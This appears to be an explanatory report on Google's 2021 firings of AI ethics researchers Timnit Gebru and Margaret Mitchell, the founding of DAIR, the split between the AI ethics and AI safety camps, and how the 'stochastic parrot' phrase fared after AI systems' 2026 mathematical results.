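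Google opened an investigation on 19 January and locked Mitchell out of its network. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) quotes a company statement that its security systems had caught an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" (moved them out of a protected network) and shared them with several accounts outside Google. That same day, Mitchell had mocked Pichai on Twitter for planning to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges, suggesting that Google wanted to "find more Black people to like you" instead of undoing the harm it had caused. Google said the lockout was automatic.

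Mitchell's union, the Alphabet Workers Union, objected to the publicity. It wrote in *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) that Google normally refused to comment on personnel matters but had publicly accused her while it was still investigating her.

Mitchell remained locked out of her work email and calendar for a month. Google fired her on Friday 19 February. According to Reuters' *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, research director Zoubin Ghahramani and a company lawyer told her team at a short-notice meeting and gave little explanation. Google said that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. It accused her of several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

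Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race & gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her lawyers said in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised such concerns. Alex Hanna, who had sent the Ethical AI team's letter in December, accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against both women. These statements offer motives for Mitchell's actions and Google's, but they do not answer the charge that she moved confidential files.

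Neither side has published the files, a list of them, or the names of the recipients. Google has not released the investigators' report, and Mitchell has not released the notes she was collecting. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the "business-sensitive documents" included anything besides correspondence about discrimination.

Both accounts could be true. Emails about workplace complaints often contain private information about colleagues, and a script can copy thousands of messages quickly. Mitchell may well have broken a security rule while gathering evidence for a genuine complaint. Google has not said how it handled similar cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have fired a less troublesome manager for the same thing. The company had a motive to get rid of a persistent critic, but without that information there is not enough evidence to call the firing retaliation.

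### Marian Croak's appointment

On 18 February, the day before Google fired Mitchell, it put ten teams working on responsible AI, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak. Croak, a Black vice president of engineering and a pioneer of internet telephony, was then responsible for keeping Google's services reliable. According to Fortune (2021), she would report to Dean, and Kacholia would no longer oversee the Ethical AI team. Google had also turned to Croak a few days after Gebru's exit, when she moderated a meeting at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network.

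Axios noted that none of Croak's research was directly about AI ethics. She already knew something of the dispute, however. She sat on an internal panel that reviewed new technology, and when Gebru told her about the Stochastic Parrots paper in 2020, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. In a video announcing her appointment, she described the field as polarised and said she wanted people to discuss fairness and safety "in a more diplomatic way".

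Gebru, who had admired Croak and confided in her, told VentureBeat it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done. The Ethical AI team had asked for Kacholia to be removed from its reporting line, but several members learned of the change from the press. Hanna complained that they were the last to know about a reorganisation their own advocacy had prompted.

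### The end of the internal investigation

Google announced on 19 February that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. Its legal team had worked on the inquiry with outside lawyers. The company declined to disclose the findings and does not appear to have published them since.

Dean wrote to staff that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and that he was sorry. He also regretted that the exit had led some women and Black employees to question their place in the company. He did not apologise to Gebru directly, Bloomberg reported, and he did not call her exit a firing. He continued to defend the decision. By then, his staff's approval of his record on diversity and inclusion had fallen by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62 percent, in an internal poll.

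The memo also said that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that Google would more than double the number of people working to retain employees. It said Google would consider diversity goals in the performance reviews of vice presidents and more senior executives, and Axios reported that part of their pay would depend on the results. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, told staff that a consulting firm would assess racial equity in the AI organisation.

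The new executive reviews partly addressed a complaint in Gebru's email to Brain Women and Allies, that nobody was accountable for the results of diversity work. In a tweet quoted by The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru said that Google was now promising things she had presumably lost her job for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". It is unclear whether the reviews still work this way. Woo, in *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies*, later reported that people doing user research on Google's devices were told to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their work or restrict access to it.

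Google also promised to simplify its review of research. Dean admitted to staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Ghahramani to clarify the rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help researchers through the process. Johnson said Google would introduce it by mid-2021 and that most papers would not need extra vetting. Ghahramani told the same meeting that Google had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

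But clearer rules did not necessarily mean more freedom. Dean had promised guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities", and a Google source told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Bloomberg reported that one of Dean's February memos gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research. Carlini had complained about lawyers' influence less than two weeks before the announcement.

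### What Google did about the demands

When VentureBeat asked what Google had done to meet the demands of the petition and the Ethical AI team, a spokesperson gave no details. The table compares the main demands with Google's public statements and press reports.

| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision on the paper to the team | Dean and Kacholia met researchers in December 2020 |
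| Explain it to the public | Published Dean's objections; withheld the investigation's findings |
| Commit to academic freedom, with clear review rules | Promised clearer rules; gave lawyers a permanent role |
| Offer Gebru a more senior job | Did not bring her back |
| Remove Kacholia from the team's reporting line | Did so in February 2021 |
| Apologise to Gebru | Dean apologised to staff; no known apology from Kacholia |
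| Stop calling the exit a resignation | Still called it one in June 2021 |
| Train managers in racial literacy | Announced no such training; tied executives' reviews to diversity |

The change in reporting line is the only demand in the table that Google clearly met in full. It required little of the company and took effect more than two months after Gebru's exit.

### Research freedom since 2021

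One of Gebru's unfinished projects shows how much control the company kept over research. In spring 2020, she wanted to use data released by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business, to study whether its technology detected pedestrians equally well regardless of skin tone. Google's lawyers asked her team to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". The work continued after her exit, but Bloomberg reported in April 2021 that Waymo would review the results before deciding whether the researchers could publish them.

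In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. A year later, Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that the company would not provide a timetable or any figures on staff and funding. Hanna, who had left that February to join Gebru's new institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". She described the approval of papers as arduous and "arbitrary", and said the outcome depended heavily on which reviewer an author got. Hanna was not a neutral source, but Google could have answered her by describing its new rules, and it declined to say whether it had changed the process.

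Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation, was more positive. He thought Google was "heading in the right direction", and said that YouTube and a few other product teams sought ethics reviews. However, he added that nobody outside the research division had to ask for one, so his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would make their products better.

In 2023 Google merged Google Brain, which had housed the Ethical AI team, with DeepMind. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince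 several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the laboratory releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google's researchers openly published the transformer, the design behind BERT, GPT-3 and most later language models, in 2017.

The researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing unflattering results would resemble what Mitchell and Carlini had complained about. But the main reason given for the new rules was competition. Investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, and published research can help rivals catch up. Google would have had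 that incentive even if it had never quarrelled with Gebru, and the sensitive topics review began about six months before she left. There is no good evidence that the 2020 dispute led to the 2025 rules.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had disbanded the DeepMind team behind AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes this as part of an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. Google also decided to move about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of DeepMind. They tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, some of them feared that their work would suffer.

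## How did the dispute shape DAIR and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety?

Gebru, Deborah Raji and Meredith Whittaker all concluded from what happened at Google that people outside AI companies have to scrutinise them. Raji, who studied audits of AI systems at the Mozilla Foundation, told Simonite that many had hoped technology companies would regulate themselves, but that everyone now knew accountability had to come from outside. Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 walkout and left Google a year later, doubted in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that even universities were independent enough, because academic AI research needs data and computing power that a few companies control.

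Raji already had evidence that outsiders could change products. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), she and Joy Buolamwini retested the face-analysis software that Buolamwini and Gebru had criticised the year before. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had released new versions, whose error rates on darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. Anyone can run photographs through software that is on sale, but outsiders could not have examined Google's use of BERT in search so easily. The Ethical AI team had won its changes to Gmail by talking to the people who built it.

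Gebru did not want companies to give up this research, and thought it could continue if the law protected the people doing it. In her 2021 Guardian article, *For truly ethical AI, its research must be independent from big tech*, she called for labour protections, antitrust measures and government money for independent institutes. She also welcomed California's Silenced No More Act, which limits the use of confidentiality agreements to hide harassment and discrimination. That law would have done little about the order to retract the Stochastic Parrots paper, because it protects workers who describe mistreatment but does not cover research findings that embarrass an employer.

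### The founding and work of DAIR

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she announced her exit. She wanted to show that an independent institution could work "instead of fighting from the inside", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) reported that DAIR began with $3.7 million from foundations. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders, and the Washington Post, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *DAIR Institute* (2021), added the Rockefeller Foundation.

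Gebru also hoped to earn money by advising on AI ethics, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). Foundation grants meant that DAIR did not have to please a technology company, though foundations have their own priorities and can stop funding it. Consulting for AI companies could bring back the pressure to please them.

Hanna left Google to join DAIR, as did Dylan Baker, a developer on the Ethical AI team. The institute is "distributed" because its researchers can stay in their own countries. They base their research questions on the needs and experience of their own communities, whereas a corporate laboratory might start from a product or a benchmark.

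One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study segregation in South Africa. Under apartheid the government forced Black South Africans into townships, and many towns are still divided along the same lines. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid in South Africa* (2021), by Raesetje Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, describes the method. They combined 6,768 satellite images of the country's nine provinces, taken between 2006 and 2017, with land-use maps and building coordinates. They labelled each pixel as part of a wealthy area, a non-wealthy area, a non-residential area or vacant land. Researchers can train a program on these labels and use it to measure how townships and rich suburbs have changed over time. CS&S, a non-profit that DAIR joined at its launch, described the aim as analysing racial segregation. Because the labels record wealth and not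 race, anyone studying race also needs other evidence about who lives where.

The Stochastic Parrots paper missed the exploitation of workers who moderate content and help train chatbots, which Gebru said she had not foreseen in VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of 'Stochastic Parrots' remain, say researchers*. In a later project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the DAIR sociologist Milagros Miceli, such workers investigate their own workplaces as "community researchers", according to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025).

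DAIR was preparing to celebrate its fifth anniversary in late 2026, with Gebru still in charge. That year she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that companies and the military should not fund it. She admired Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools to revive a language and runs them on its own computers instead of renting Google's or Amazon's. DAIR had tried to copy some of its practices.

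### A split older than the dispute

The dispute did not create the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. The AI ethics camp prioritises present harms, such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and corporate power, while the AI safety camp prioritises the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe.

Gebru had taken a side in the divide between AI ethics and AI safety years before she joined Google. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he called AI an existential risk when climate change seemed the obvious one. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. In 2016, after a conference with only a handful of Black researchers among thousands of people, she wrote on Facebook that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about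 machines taking over the world.

Other researchers were already trying to bring the camps together. Seth Baum published *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* in 2019. At Google, managers objected to a paper on costs, data and misleading text. The quarrel was not about existential risk, and no one in it was defending the AI safety camp.

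The affair probably deepened the distrust between the AI ethics and AI safety camps. It gave the ethics camp a famous case of a company removing its critics, at a time when many leading safety researchers worked for AI companies or relied on donations from technology billionaires.

### How the divide hardened

Gebru wrote about that money in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Wired, 2022). Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and many give priority to preventing human extinction. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, had also invested heavily in Anthropic. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had just collapsed. Gebru argued that a few rich donors had turned a speculative danger into a leading research priority, while people in the same circles paid for companies racing to build the technology they feared.

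In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, and the paper's four named authors replied within days on DAIR's website. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made text and images, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that the harms came from the decisions of people and companies, so governments should require companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems produce. In 2021 Gebru had herself called for AI development to slow down, and she disagreed with the signatories more about the reasons for acting than about what to do.

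Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the most hostile account of the AI safety camp in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four welcome, in different ways, technology that transforms humanity or spreads intelligence through space. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced the movements to twentieth-century eugenics through shared members and a shared wish to perfect the species. They argued that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system able to do almost any intellectual task. They also said that engineers cannot properly test a system with no defined purpose and should build tools for specific jobs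 instead.

Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. The history also cannot settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a belief with ugly origins can still be true. Many people in the AI safety camp would accept the argument about testing, which does not depend on the history.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. When CNN asked him about Gebru and other earlier critics, he said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Whittaker responded that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking real risks. Hinton later said that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention but that he still considered takeover the greater threat.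 Extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program, but Hinton's comparison assumes that takeover is likely enough to worry about, which Gebru disputes.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer and the brother of Gebru's former manager, had signed the pause letter. He argued in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that worrying about future catastrophes was no reason to neglect present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation.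 These results counter the claim that such warnings distract the public, but they don't address Gebru's complaint about donors, because the experiments did not measure where research money goes.

Some researchers reject the division. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), argued that people can take both kinds of risk seriously. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much safety research deals with practical faults in existing systems. The camps also share some goals, including outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but a foundation with a limited budget must still decide which problem to fund first.

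### Gebru and Mitchell since 2021

Gebru has not softened her view of existential risk. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that company leaders were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She told Duran that the coded message was that the right people had to control the "machine god" to prevent an apocalypse.

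Some evidence supports her view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 to license powerful AI systems, a rule that large companies could meet more easily than small ones. But in 2024 safety groups backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe and face lawsuits if they did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Many people who warn of extinction also have no stake in an AI company.

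Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due out in the United States in February 2027. The publisher calls it "part memoir and part manifesto" and says it describes how the technology industry's ideologies and egos have damaged the environment, economies and people's lives. Her main theme is not new, although the subtitle suggests a great change of mind. When she launched DAIR in 2021, she was already complaining that people had raised AI to "a superhuman level" and come to see it as inevitable.

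Mitchell returned to industry later in 2021, when she joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for anyone to download. She became its chief ethics scientist. In 2022 she and hundreds of others co-authored BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. The project documented its training data, which covered 46 human languages. Mitchell seems to have concluded that a very large model can be worth building if its makers work openly and record what goes into it. Gebru, by contrast, has focused on small, specialised tools.

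Mitchell has also moved closer to the AI safety camp's concern about loss of control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), she and three Hugging Face colleagues argued that the more control people hand to an AI system, the greater the danger to them, including to their lives. She has not joined the AI safety camp, and she came to this concern from the ethics of existing products.

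### From paper title to slogan

"Stochastic parrot" was at first only the paper's description of a language model. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to Tyson in *LLM?*, Bender thought he had totally missed the point. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) followed the question of whether a person is "just a stochastic parrot" with a definition of dehumanisation.

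DAIR held an event called *Stochastic Parrots Day* in March 2023, and Weil profiled Bender for New York magazine that month. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By 2025 the parrot stood for one side of an argument, and the Computer History Museum held *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of a paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

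Many people also used it to mean that language models could never really reason. Bender had made a similar claim with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", a model trained only on text. That same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers about 80 percent of the time.

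### What the proofs of 2026 imply

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) meant the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke, but some readers scolded him for demeaning the models.

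The proof shows that "stochastic parrot" is wrong as a limit on what AI models can do, because the models had no accepted proof to copy and Lean rejects an argument with a single invalid step. A defender could fairly read the 2020 and 2021 papers as covering only pure language models, whereas developers also train today's systems by rewarding correct answers and let them use tools such as proof checkers. On that reading, the phrase does not apply to today's systems, so nobody can use it to predict what they will fail to do.

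Bender and colleagues had argued that no intention to communicate lies behind a language model's text, and that the text rests on no internal picture of the world or of the reader. The claim about intent still stands, because Lean checks only logic, and a proof does not show that a model means anything by its words. But the claim that models have no internal picture of the world was already in doubt before 2026. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal record of the board, and when they altered that record, its moves changed to match.

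The proofs do not address most of the paper's other warnings. They do not reduce the energy that training uses, make internet text more representative or show what a training set contains. Readers can still mistake fluent text for reliable advice, and Lean cannot check a translation or a news summary.

Mathematicians have since raised similar questions about accountability. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could take responsibility for the proof or understand it, and called for democratic oversight of AI companies. It also doubted that anyone could be certain the proof was correct, but the Lean community certified it the next day. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people understanding. Under their definition,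 mathematicians would not call the result a proof, but the hypothesis would still be true.

Bender, Mitchell and Gebru have answered the wider challenge in different ways, mostly before the Riemann proof. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term covers unrelated technologies, from protein prediction to chatbots, so success in one is little evidence about another. Her argument applies less well to the Riemann proof, because it came from Claude, the same family of models that people use as a chatbot. In August Bender promoted a newsletter on leaving the "uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. Mitchell published an essay that year, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Gebru told Duran in November that "magical machine gods don't exist". Her description of the systems as faulty and unreliable no longer fits what they can do in mathematics.

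Others have tried to keep the phrase "stochastic parrot" by using it differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, takes it to mean systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, criticise both those who use the phrase to dismiss language models and those who soften their criticism as the models improve. They ask instead "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", a question that applies however capable the system is.
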